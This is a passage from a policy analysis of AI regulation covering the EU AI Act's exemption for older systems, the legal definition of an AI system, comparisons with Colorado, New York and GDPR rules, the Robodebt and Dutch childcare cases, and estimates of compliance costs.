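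The size of the incentive depends on how long a firm expects its design to last. In the example, launching two months early was worth 50,000 euros to a firm that redesigned its product in 2029. If the firm waited until early 2035 to redesign it, the early launch would be worth 350,000, or seven years of upkeep, and the firm would also pay for its first assessment seven years later than its rival. Only a firm that never redesigned the product would save the 200,000 for the assessment as well. A firm whose tool won't be ready until 2029 gains little by releasing a half-built version in 2027, since finishing it would probably be a significant change. The exemption is therefore most attractive to firms that are nearly ready anyway and to firms whose products seldom change. These need not be old companies, since a start-up founded in 2027 can obtain the exemption, while an established firm cannot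 obtain it for a new product in 2028.

The exemption may also be easy to obtain. Placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and recital 39 requires only one unit. A provider could try to qualify with a single customer in November 2027.

CERRE discusses whether a private preview, in which a company shows an early version to chosen customers, is still testing or already a launch. Companies usually want it to count as testing, because a launch brings duties. Before the cut-off, however, a provider of high-risk software would want it to count as a launch, because that secures the exemption. If regulators read "placing on the market" narrowly to protect testers, they would also make it harder to claim an exemption based on one preview.

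The cut-off is still a year away, and nobody has shown that firms are bringing launches forward. A firm that did so to avoid the Act would have little reason to announce it.

### Does software change too often to stay exempt?

Unlike a boiler, a hiring tool may change every week. If ordinary updates end the exemption, most exempt systems will soon come under the Act, and the problem critics raise will be temporary. An update ends the exemption only if it is a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

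CERRE describes four changes that an employer or its supplier might make to a hiring tool and finds each of them ambiguous:

- The employer extends the tool from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises.
- It periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the supplier provides.
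- The supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026. CERRE recommends that they include lists of changes that do and don't count. EU regulators already use such guidance, which includes software examples and a flowchart, to decide when an older medical device loses its temporary exemption.

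CERRE also wants the definition to exclude routine updates as a rule, so that firms aren't afraid to improve their products. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input, though the author alone is responsible for the conclusions. The advice is reasonable for a system that has passed an assessment. Its provider has already tested it and must keep monitoring it, so repeating the paperwork after every update would achieve little.

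The November firm's tool is exempt, so nobody has had to assess it, and each update that doesn't count leaves the exemption in place. A lenient definition that spares the January firm unnecessary work could therefore keep the November firm outside the Act for years. American regulators faced a similar dilemma over what counted as modifying a power plant, although a plant under the full rules didn't need a new permit every time its owner did routine work.

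The definition is also hard to apply to exempt systems, because it compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system has never had. CERRE raises this difficulty for general-purpose chatbots, which also lack an assessed baseline. On one reading, the provider of an exempt tool never planned for any change in an assessment, so every change that affects accuracy or bias counts, and the first serious retraining ends the exemption. On another, the tool never had to comply, so a change cannot affect its compliance and only a change of purpose could count.

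The stricter reading is more consistent with the rest of the Act. Systems that keep learning after launch can change without a new assessment only within limits the provider set and documented beforehand. A provider that documented nothing should not have more freedom than one that documented its limits. But until the Commission adopts this reading in its guidelines, a provider can defend the looser one.

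Even a strict definition could miss gradual change, since a provider might retrain its tool every month for eight years without any single retraining being significant. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it notes that this would add to firms' costs. The case for such checks is stronger for exempt systems, because nobody else is checking them under the Act.

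A tool can also change without its provider doing anything. If it sends each CV to an online general-purpose model and the model's developer replaces that model with a new version, the rankings change, though the tool's own code does not. CERRE gives a comparable case from a hospital, where a routine update to software that scores patients' surgical risk alters the behaviour of two other systems that rely on the score. Neither the article nor recital 39 addresses such changes.

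### How many systems are exempt?

No regulator or researcher appears to have published an estimate of how many systems are exempt. Soares quotes Vranken's view that "a large part" of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 will never have to comply, but neither he nor the data protection authorities gave a number. The Commission's best-known figure, its estimate when it proposed the Act that 85% of AI systems would remain unregulated, concerns low-risk uses such as spam filters, not older systems. The EU database in which providers must register high-risk systems won't provide a count either, because older systems are exempt from registration.

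Article 111 will exempt every hiring, credit or exam system already on sale to private customers on 2 December 2027. After that, the number of exempt systems can only fall. If a fifth of the remaining systems disappear or change significantly each year, about a third of the original group will still be exempt after five years and a tenth after ten. If half do, only 3% will be exempt after five years. The true rate is unknown and will depend partly on the guidelines, since a broad definition of significant change would end exemptions faster.

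### Generated content and general-purpose models

Legislators set deadlines for the remaining two groups that apply whether or not the product changes. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that a computer can recognise it as artificial, for example with a watermark. Systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December 2026. *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025) reports that the Commission had proposed giving older systems until 2 February 2027. Legislators evidently thought four months was enough to add a technical feature to a product already in use.

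The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all qualify for the extra two years. GPT-5 does not, because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025.

Developers in both groups must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires them to name the main public datasets, state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the internet domains they used most heavily when collecting material from the web. Large developers must list the top 10% of domains, and small ones have a shorter list. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers of older models don't have to retrain them, and can leave gaps in the summary if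 the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, provided that they disclose and justify the gaps.

AI companies replace their models quickly, so they may withdraw some before this grace period ends in August 2027. They will probably never publish summaries for those models. In the same guidelines, the Commission treats whatever a developer later builds on one large training run as the same model. A developer could therefore argue that a model released before August 2025 and updated in 2026 still has until August 2027, whereas a hiring tool loses its exemption if the developer changes it enough.

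### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, a similar law that California passed in 2024, gives older systems no extra time. Since 1 January 2026, developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of the training data on their websites. The law covers systems released on or after 1 January 2022, including ChatGPT. The summary must address twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

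AB 2013 set the same deadline for older and newer systems, so a developer gained nothing by releasing its system early. A developer that substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining it in a way that materially changes its performance, must post documentation for the new version. This is a small burden, so the law hardly discourages improvements. The European rule is broader in that it has no earliest release date. A model from 2020 that is still on offer must comply by August 2027, whereas AB 2013 doesn't apply to a system from 2020 unless its developer has substantially modified it since.

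Disclosure is one of the easier duties to apply to older products. Shavell's case for exemptions rests on equipment that is expensive to replace, but a developer that kept records can describe its old training data without changing the model. Several of the EU's high-risk duties also leave the model unchanged, including registering a system, writing instructions for customers and telling job applicants that an employer uses it. Others, such as the requirements for training data, might force a provider to rebuild the product. Legislators could have exempted older hiring and credit systems only from the duties that might require rebuilding, and applied the others from December 2027.

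## Do older algorithms escape because the law does not count them as AI?

Exemptions by date matter only for systems that the EU AI Act would otherwise cover. The Act does not cover software that falls outside its definition of an AI system, regardless of when that software enters service. The owner can also redesign the software freely, as long as the new version does not meet the definition either.

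### What counts as an AI system

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after it goes into use, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Legislators amended other parts of Article 3 in 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) but did not change this definition.

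Under the EU AI Act's definition, whether a program counts as AI depends almost entirely on whether it performs inference. The other criteria exclude very little, since every program runs on a machine, adaptation is optional, and a program has enough autonomy if it works out a result that nobody specified by hand. *Recital 12* of the Act explains inference by distinguishing AI from simpler traditional software and from systems based on rules that only people have defined. It counts machine learning as inference, but also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which software reasons from knowledge that people have encoded. Since people write that knowledge down as rules, the recital seems to both include and exclude these systems.

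The European Commission tried to clarify the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it published as a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted that July. The guidelines count spam filters, fraud detectors trained on past transactions, and early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems. They exclude databases, ordinary spreadsheets, forecasts that just repeat an average, and a chess program that searches possible moves using a scoring formula its programmers wrote.

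The guidelines also exclude some uses of "linear or logistic regression", statistical methods that estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome. The Commission accepts that these methods can infer, but thinks these uses do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats a system's established use over many years as one sign of this, though Article 3 contains no such test. A method's age therefore counts in favour of leaving it unregulated, and a footnote adds that older systems benefit from the exemption by date "in any case".

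The guidelines had a poor reception. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called them unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Data Protection Report's legal analysis, *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), found no obvious logic behind the examples and said the Commission had made the recital's contradictions about human-written rules worse. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

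### One loan, three lenders

Suppose someone applies to three lenders for 10,000 euros. The applicant missed a payment last year and started a new job eight months ago. Each lender leaves the decision to software, and all three refuse.

One lender uses a points system that its credit officers wrote in the 1990s. Every applicant starts with 50 points and needs at least 20 to get the loan. A missed payment in the past two years takes off 30 points and less than a year in the job takes off 20, so an applicant with both scores zero and does not get the loan.

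Another lender uses logistic regression. A computer went through the lender's past loans and found the weights that best separated borrowers who repaid from borrowers who did not. The estimated probability of default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 1.2 × (missed payment) + 0.8 × (new job)

Each factor is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Here z is −1, so p is about 27%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%.

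The last lender trained a neural network on several hundred details of past borrowers' bank transactions. The network also puts the risk at 27%, but nobody can tell why by looking at its many thousands of weights.

The points system and the regression would give the same answer to every applicant. Someone with only a missed payment keeps 20 points under the points system and has a 14% risk under the regression, so both lenders approve. Someone with only a new job keeps 30 points and has a 10% risk, and both approve. The officers' penalties are the regression's weights multiplied by 25. The only difference is that people chose the penalties, while a computer estimated the weights.

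The neural network is clearly an AI system. It is also high-risk, because Annex III of the Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

The points system is probably not an AI system, since people defined all its rules. It might count as one if the lender had encoded several hundred rules from its most experienced officers and the software combined them. For example, the software might conclude from a short trading history that an applicant's income is unstable, and from the unstable income that the applicant needs a guarantor. Such a system would resemble the expert systems that the Commission counts as AI. Legislators evidently expected some such cases, because Article 10 has a separate data rule for high-risk systems not trained on data.

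The regression is hard to classify. It learns from labelled examples, which is how the Commission describes supervised machine learning. The European Commission's *Essential Services* also gives a credit score based on payment behaviour and income as an example of a high-risk use, without mentioning any technique. But the guidelines name logistic regression among the exclusions. Luca Bertuzzi, in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025), reported this as a plain exclusion, while the lawyers at Data Protection Report wrote only that regression "could" fall outside the definition.

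The passage can also be read more narrowly, as covering only systems that improve, speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. Its examples are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth allocation, neither of which decides anything about a person. On this reading, a regression that refuses people loans is still AI. This seems the better view, since legislators listed credit scoring as high-risk and much of the credit scoring they knew was regression. But a lender that disagrees can point to the Commission's wording, and a national regulator may hesitate to fine it for relying on that wording.

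The EU Court of Justice may rule on the AI Act's definition of AI in a dispute over a Bulgarian phone bill. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that a telecoms company sued a customer for unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the software calculating the fees fell under the Act's right to an explanation. A Sofia court sent the EU Court 17 questions in November 2024. The case was still undecided in May 2026, when Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued that the claim could not yet succeed under the Act, partly because of timing. The Court could therefore decide the case without interpreting the definition.

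### Laws that attach to the decision

Other legislators have based their laws on what a system is used for. The table shows how four laws would treat software built in each of the three ways. New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion, so its row assumes a tool that ranks job applicants.

| Law | Hand-written points | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside | Unclear | Inside |
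| GDPR, Article 22 | Inside if no person is really involved | Same | Same |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Outside | Inside if it dominates the decision | Same |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Inside if it materially influences the decision | Same | Same |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. The article does not mention AI, and it has applied to both old and new systems since May 2018.

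Its weak point was the word "solely". A credit agency could argue that it only supplied a number and the bank decided, while the bank could argue that an employee had looked at the file. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency gave her only an outline, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants would have a gap in their legal protection, because the agency would not be making a decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

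SCHUFA has long calculated its scores mainly by logistic regression, so the Court applied Article 22 to a technique that the Commission's guidelines may leave outside the AI Act. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a refused phone contract costing 10 euros a month, the Court added that companies must explain how they actually used a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Article 22 doesn't apply, however old or new the software is, if a loan officer really weighs each application and often departs from the score.

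New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated hiring tools based on both how they were built and how employers use them. Employers may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, so an employer that bought its tool in 2010 has the same duty as one that bought it last month. The city's rules cover only tools in which a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights, which excludes scoring systems whose points people set by hand. The rules also apply only if the employer relies on the tool alone, weights it above every other factor, or allows it to override a human conclusion.

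Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that description. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. An outsider cannot tell whether the others broke the law, do not use such tools, or decided that the output never outweighs everything else. Defining a law's scope by use therefore creates a boundary problem too, because how much people rely on a score is harder to inspect than the score's formula.

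Colorado's legislators have tried both approaches. Their 2024 AI law used a definition of AI centred on inference, much like the EU's, but it never took effect. The National Law Review reports that xAI sued to block it and a magistrate's order stopped the state from enforcing it. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

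The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output used to help make decisions about individuals. Duties apply when the output materially influences a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. All three lenders would have to tell applicants that they use the technology and, within 30 days of a refusal, describe its role in the decision. They would also have to let applicants correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

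The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it does not matter when a lender installed its software. But the law still treats some techniques differently. It does not cover spreadsheets that need human analysis unless they use machine learning, so a loan officer who worked out the 1990s points in a spreadsheet might have no duties under it.

The wide scope came with lighter duties. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. Its replacement mostly requires notices, records and a chance of review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct the problem. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, are narrower in that they apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view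 from DC*).

Colorado's law could still change before it is enforced. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and his department held a hearing on an interim draft on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The draft kept the January date, though the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to renew its challenge.

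### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two governments have shown how much harm automated decisions can do without advanced technology. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The agency took each person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what the person had reported each fortnight.

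The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then had no income in the second half and correctly claimed benefits. The average over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the software counted 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The automated system sent out about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

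The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully demanded at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 750 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission heard from families who linked relatives' deaths to the scheme.

If an EU country ran Robodebt today, the AI Act would probably not cover it. Annex III covers systems like Robodebt, which public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but only if they are AI systems. Robodebt divided income by 26, a rule that people defined, and the Commission's examples of software outside the Act include programs that calculate averages. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission repeated that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act. Article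 22 of the GDPR would apply to debts raised without human involvement, although a national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

Colorado's law would fit the case better. It covers public benefits and has no exception for simple arithmetic inside a larger system. However, it binds any "person doing business in Colorado" and doesn't settle whether that includes a state agency. Its remedies would also have been modest. A notice explaining the calculation and a review by a trained person could have stopped many individual debts, but the scheme's basic fault was that it was unlawful, and officials had been advised of this before it began.

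The Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, leaving families owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a risk model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to be wrong. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised some 40,000 parents as victims. Authorities had also placed more than a thousand children from the affected families in care.

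The AI Act would cover the risk model. It learned from data, and the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include AI that flags benefit applications for signs of fraud, even when a human takes over afterwards. The tax authority would have had to test the model for bias, document it and train the staff who used it. A benefits office that did the same job with a plain regression could argue that the guidelines exclude it. Much of the damage also came from officials and courts reading the benefits law as all-or-nothing, with or without a risk score, and no AI law would have changed that reading.

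Colorado's law, by contrast, might miss the Dutch model because it excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. Data protection law did cover the model. In 2021, long after the harm, the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for how it handled applicants' nationality.

### Should the rule follow the function or the technique?

Robodebt is a strong argument for regulating by function, because its false debts harmed people even though the software was simple. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend that regulators target uses and their impact, and rely on technical features sparingly. Their main concern is general-purpose models, where features such as model size are easy to measure but are a poor guide to harm. They also note that software for hiring, credit scoring and tenant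 screening raises similar problems of fairness, transparency and accountability, even though its technical design varies. A rule that applies to the decision, whatever software is used, can address those problems together.

Regulating by technique can also distort competition. An established bank with a thirty-year-old scorecard has no duties under the AI Act, or arguably none, while a start-up that uses machine learning to find good borrowers the scorecard rejects must comply in full. The start-up could avoid the duties by using a scorecard too, but then it would have nothing new to offer. This incumbency effect may last longer than the exemption for systems that predate the rules, because the bank can improve its scorecard without losing the advantage. A definition by technique also encourages relabelling, since a company that advertises its product as AI has an incentive to describe it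 to regulators as statistics.

Defenders of the EU's approach reply that techniques which learn from data bring additional risks. A model trained on a bank's past decisions can reproduce the prejudices behind them. It may use a stand-in for a forbidden factor, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity, without anyone intending it, and it can change each time the provider retrains it. Hand-written rules can be just as unfair, but a lawyer can read them. Applying the full high-risk duties to every formula would also cost a great deal, and many of those duties, such as checking the quality of training data, would make no sense for rules that use none.

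The reply is sound, but it only supports a line between written and learned rules, and the Commission drew its line elsewhere. Logistic regression can learn prejudices from past decisions, as a neural network can. Its advantage is that a person can read its weights, which is a reason to lighten its duties on explanation but not to remove all its duties. Readability did not protect people from Robodebt either, since the error was obvious to anyone who saw the formula and the scheme still ran for more than four years.

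A law could combine the two positions by attaching some duties to the decision and others to the technique. Notice, explanation and human review make sense for any software that refuses someone a loan, while checks on training data make sense only for trained models. Article 10 of the AI Act already does this for high-risk systems, since providers that train a model must meet quality standards for all their data and other providers only for their test data. Extending this approach to software outside the Act's definition of AI would subject the oldest scorecards to some duties for the first time, and would add to the compliance costs that EU legislators spent 2026 trying to reduce.

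## What does compliance with AI rules cost, and who feels it most?

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun, so every published figure for their cost is either a forecast or a company's answer to a survey. Most of the forecasts are based on one study, which the European Commission ordered before it proposed the Act, but some still contradict each other.

### How the 2021 study counted

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that compliance would cost 29,277 euros a year for a system that cost 170,000 euros to develop, or 17% of the development cost. The team came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. They used a method that the German statistical office applies to new laws. They listed the tasks that each requirement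 would create, such as checking data or filling in forms, and multiplied the time such tasks usually take by a wage of 32 euros an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff and purchases such as security tests.

Companies already do some of this work without a law, and they get quicker with practice. Allowing for both, the team expected the cost to fall to 18,629 euros, or 11%, by 2025. Other choices made the estimate too low. The team assumed a wage of 32 euros an hour, which most experts at a workshop thought was less than AI specialists earn, and it left out outside legal advice and the cost of launching late.

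The evidence is thinnest for the biggest cost, the quality management system. This consists of a firm's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, with someone in charge of them. The estimate rests on two interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching a single medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought his figures were the most realistic.

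The table sets the study's estimates beside the main duties of a provider.

| Duty | How the cost behaves | Estimate (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Fixed per firm, rising somewhat with staff | 180,000–292,550 to set up, then 71,400 a year |
| Risk management | Fixed per system | No separate figure |
| Data checks | Fixed per system | 2,763 a year |
| Documentation and logs | Fixed per system | 4,390 a year |
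| Information for customers | Fixed per system | 3,627 a year |
| Human oversight | Fixed per system for the provider, grows with use for the customer | 7,764 a year |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Fixed per system | 10,733 a year |
| Outside examination of one product | Fixed per system | 16,800–23,000 |
| Registration | Fixed per system | 200 |
| Monitoring after sale | Partly grows with sales | No separate figure |

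The study treated the outside examination as an alternative to an audited quality system, so a firm would not pay for both. Cobbaert puts the cost of setting up a quality system and documenting one product at 193,000–330,050 euros. Providers of hiring software do not have to pay auditors' fees, and without those fees the figure falls to about 125,000–225,000 euros.

Renda and colleagues also estimated how compliance costs vary with firm size, assuming that half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed and half rise with the number of staff. By their formula, a firm of 100 people with no quality system would pay 264,400 to 401,450 euros in its first year, and a firm of ten would pay about 177,000 to 252,000. The smaller firm would pay more than six times as much per employee.

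### Ten customers or ten thousand

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool for 5,000 euros a year per customer. It pays 29,277 euros, the study's figure, for the duties attached to the system, and 62,400 euros for the one full-time employee who looks after the quality system in Cobbaert's example. This calculation assumes that monitoring the tool after sale costs 50 euros per customer, and it leaves out set-up costs.

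| Euros a year | 10 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Duties for the system | 29,277 | 29,277 |
| Running the quality system | 62,400 | 62,400 |
| Monitoring | 500 | 500,000 |
| Total compliance cost | 92,177 | 591,677 |
| Cost per customer | 9,218 | 59 |
| Share of revenue | 184% | 1.2% |

The product cannot survive with ten customers. Compliance costs fall below a tenth of revenue only at the 204th customer, so a start-up needs enough money to cover them until then. The small provider's compliance cost per customer is about 156 times the large provider's. The ratio would be 1,000 without monitoring, the only compliance cost that grows with sales.

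What customers pay matters more than how many there are. A company that sells a specialised system to ten banks for 200,000 euros each would spend under 5% of its revenue on the same duties. Compliance also costs much less for a second product than for the first, because the quality system already exists and only the 29,277 euros recur. The burden is greatest for a firm with one low-priced product, few customers and no earlier experience of product regulation.

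### Where the 31 billion euros came from

A much larger estimate made headlines in July 2021. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The think tank put the cost to European businesses at 10.9 billion euros a year by 2025.

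*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply from the study's own team, objected that Mueller had apparently applied the study's 17% to all investment in AI. The study's higher forecast of AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 adds up to 182 billion euros, and 17% of that is Mueller's 31 billion. But the costly duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems and the Commission estimated at 5% to 15%. The 17% is also the cost for a company that does none of the required work already.

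With both corrections, the study's own figure for the EU in 2025 was 347 to 726 million euros. Outside certification would raise the upper end to about 1.5 billion, still only a seventh of the Center's number. CEPS clearly had the stronger case on the total. It also pointed out that the Center had counted whole sectors, such as education and finance, as high-risk, when the Act lists particular uses within them.

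A more recent figure may result from a similar mistake. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports an estimate by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the Act costs 3.3 billion euros a year. That is exactly the study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. If DIGITALEUROPE took its figure from the study, it has overstated the European cost more than fourfold.

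### The 400,000 euro start-up

The Center also warned that a small business could pay up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk product that needs a quality system. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the claim was false, and CEPS suggested that the Center had reached that figure by adding 330,000 euros of set-up costs to 71,400 euros of upkeep.

The Center was closer to the truth on this point than its critics acknowledged. The study does the same addition and gives 401,450 euros as the upper estimate for a 100-person firm in its first year. The Center mistakenly applied this figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, for which the study gives 216,000 to 319,000 euros.

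The more serious dispute was over whether to count the cost of the quality system at all. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff call it "misleading" to do so, because most companies that make AI already have one. That is plausible for makers of medical devices or machinery, whose customers and regulators have long expected it, but much less so for a four-person company that makes CV-sorting software. Renda and colleagues thought the expense could keep newcomers out of lightly regulated industries while hardly affecting companies that had already paid it. They estimate that bringing one product to market costs a firm 117,750 to 174,800 euros if it only has to upgrade an existing system, and 193,000 to 330,050 euros if it starts from nothing. This incumbency effect favours firms with experience of regulation over newcomers to it, regardless of size.

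*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) have since repeated the 400,000 euro figure. Marino and Lane cite *Voices from the Frontline* (Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, 2024), which is based on interviews with 21 companies that were mostly favourable towards the planned law. Since Koh and colleagues give the same number as the Center, it probably comes from the same medical device company, and it should not count as a separate confirmation.

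The Commission's own estimate was lower than any of these. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that the extra cost would be 6% to 10% of the investment in a high-risk system, or 10,200 to 17,000 euros for a 170,000-euro system. It described this as a theoretical maximum.

These totals exclude products that companies decide not to build. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated uses altogether, which would lower total compliance costs but also reduce competition. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the study on these grounds, because total compliance costs do not show whether small firms suffer disproportionately or how much of the cost customers pay.

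### What companies say they spend

Surveys do not settle what compliance costs, because they are small and most ask about expectations. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people in companies that develop software. Only one organisation had fully put the Act's requirements into practice, and 40% were experimenting or adapting their processes. Most of the work was still manual. Because only one organisation had finished, it is too early to calculate an average cost.

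TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade group for app developers, in which 58% of developers in the EU and Britain said regulation had delayed a launch. Average losses ranged from 94,000 to 322,000 euros a year per firm, large sums for small developers, and the companies blamed legal uncertainty. The high-risk duties had not yet begun, so the survey measured the cost of not knowing what the law would require. The losses were also self-reported, and a trade group has an interest in high figures.

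The Commission also relied on a survey when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that complying without official standards would cost 34% more than complying with them, or an extra 68 to 204 million euros a year across the EU. The survey covered companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early. A fifth expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

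The average expected increase is 34% only if respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting none. Among those who gave one, the average is about 57%. The percentages would also fit a group of just 15 companies, and nearly half of the firms in the wider survey had more than 750 employees. An increase is believable, since a firm without a standard has to work out for itself what the law means. But the 34% figure is little better than a guess, and it is almost no evidence about small firms.

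### General-purpose models

The 2021 study does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, because the Commission's original proposal had no separate chapter on them. The same reasoning about fixed costs applies to these duties, with compliance costs measured against training costs instead of revenue.

Suppose a developer employs 20 people at 150,000 euros each to test a model for dangerous abilities, document it and follow up incidents. That costs 3 million euros a year, equal to 1% of a 300 million euro training budget and 30% of a 10 million euro one. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes about the same experts and weeks of work in both cases, so testing costs more relative to training when training is cheaper.

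Under the Act, the second developer would usually avoid most of this burden, because the testing duties cover only models with systemic risk. Its remaining duties are mainly documentation and a copyright policy. If one employee can handle them, they cost 150,000 euros, or 1.5% of its training bill. So the burden on small developers of general-purpose models depends mostly on where the law sets the threshold for systemic risk.

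### Does the relief for small firms help?

Relief would make little difference unless it cut the cost of the quality system, which accounts for two-thirds of the small provider's compliance costs in the hiring example. The Act originally offered a simplified quality system only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to all small and medium-sized companies. It estimated that about 7,000 more firms with high-risk systems would benefit, but did not say how much each would save. If simplification halved the cost of running the quality system, the provider of the hiring tool would need 135 customers instead of 204 to bring compliance costs below a tenth of revenue. Even then, a company with ten customers would spend more on compliance than it earned.

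Help with documentation is worth far less. The Commission expected simplified documents to save about 2,000 euros per system for small mid-caps, which are firms with fewer than 750 employees that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. That comes to 2.5 million euros a year across the 1,250 firms affected. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, supported extending the simplified documents to these firms, but a company with several hundred employees will not decide whether to launch a product based on 2,000 euros.

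The Commission said its amendments would save 297 to 433 million euros in total. About 223 million of that, between half and three-quarters, was to come from removing the duty on staff AI literacy. The European Union only weakened that duty in the end, so part of the saving will not happen. Most of the rest was to come from the postponement, which benefits large providers as much as small ones.

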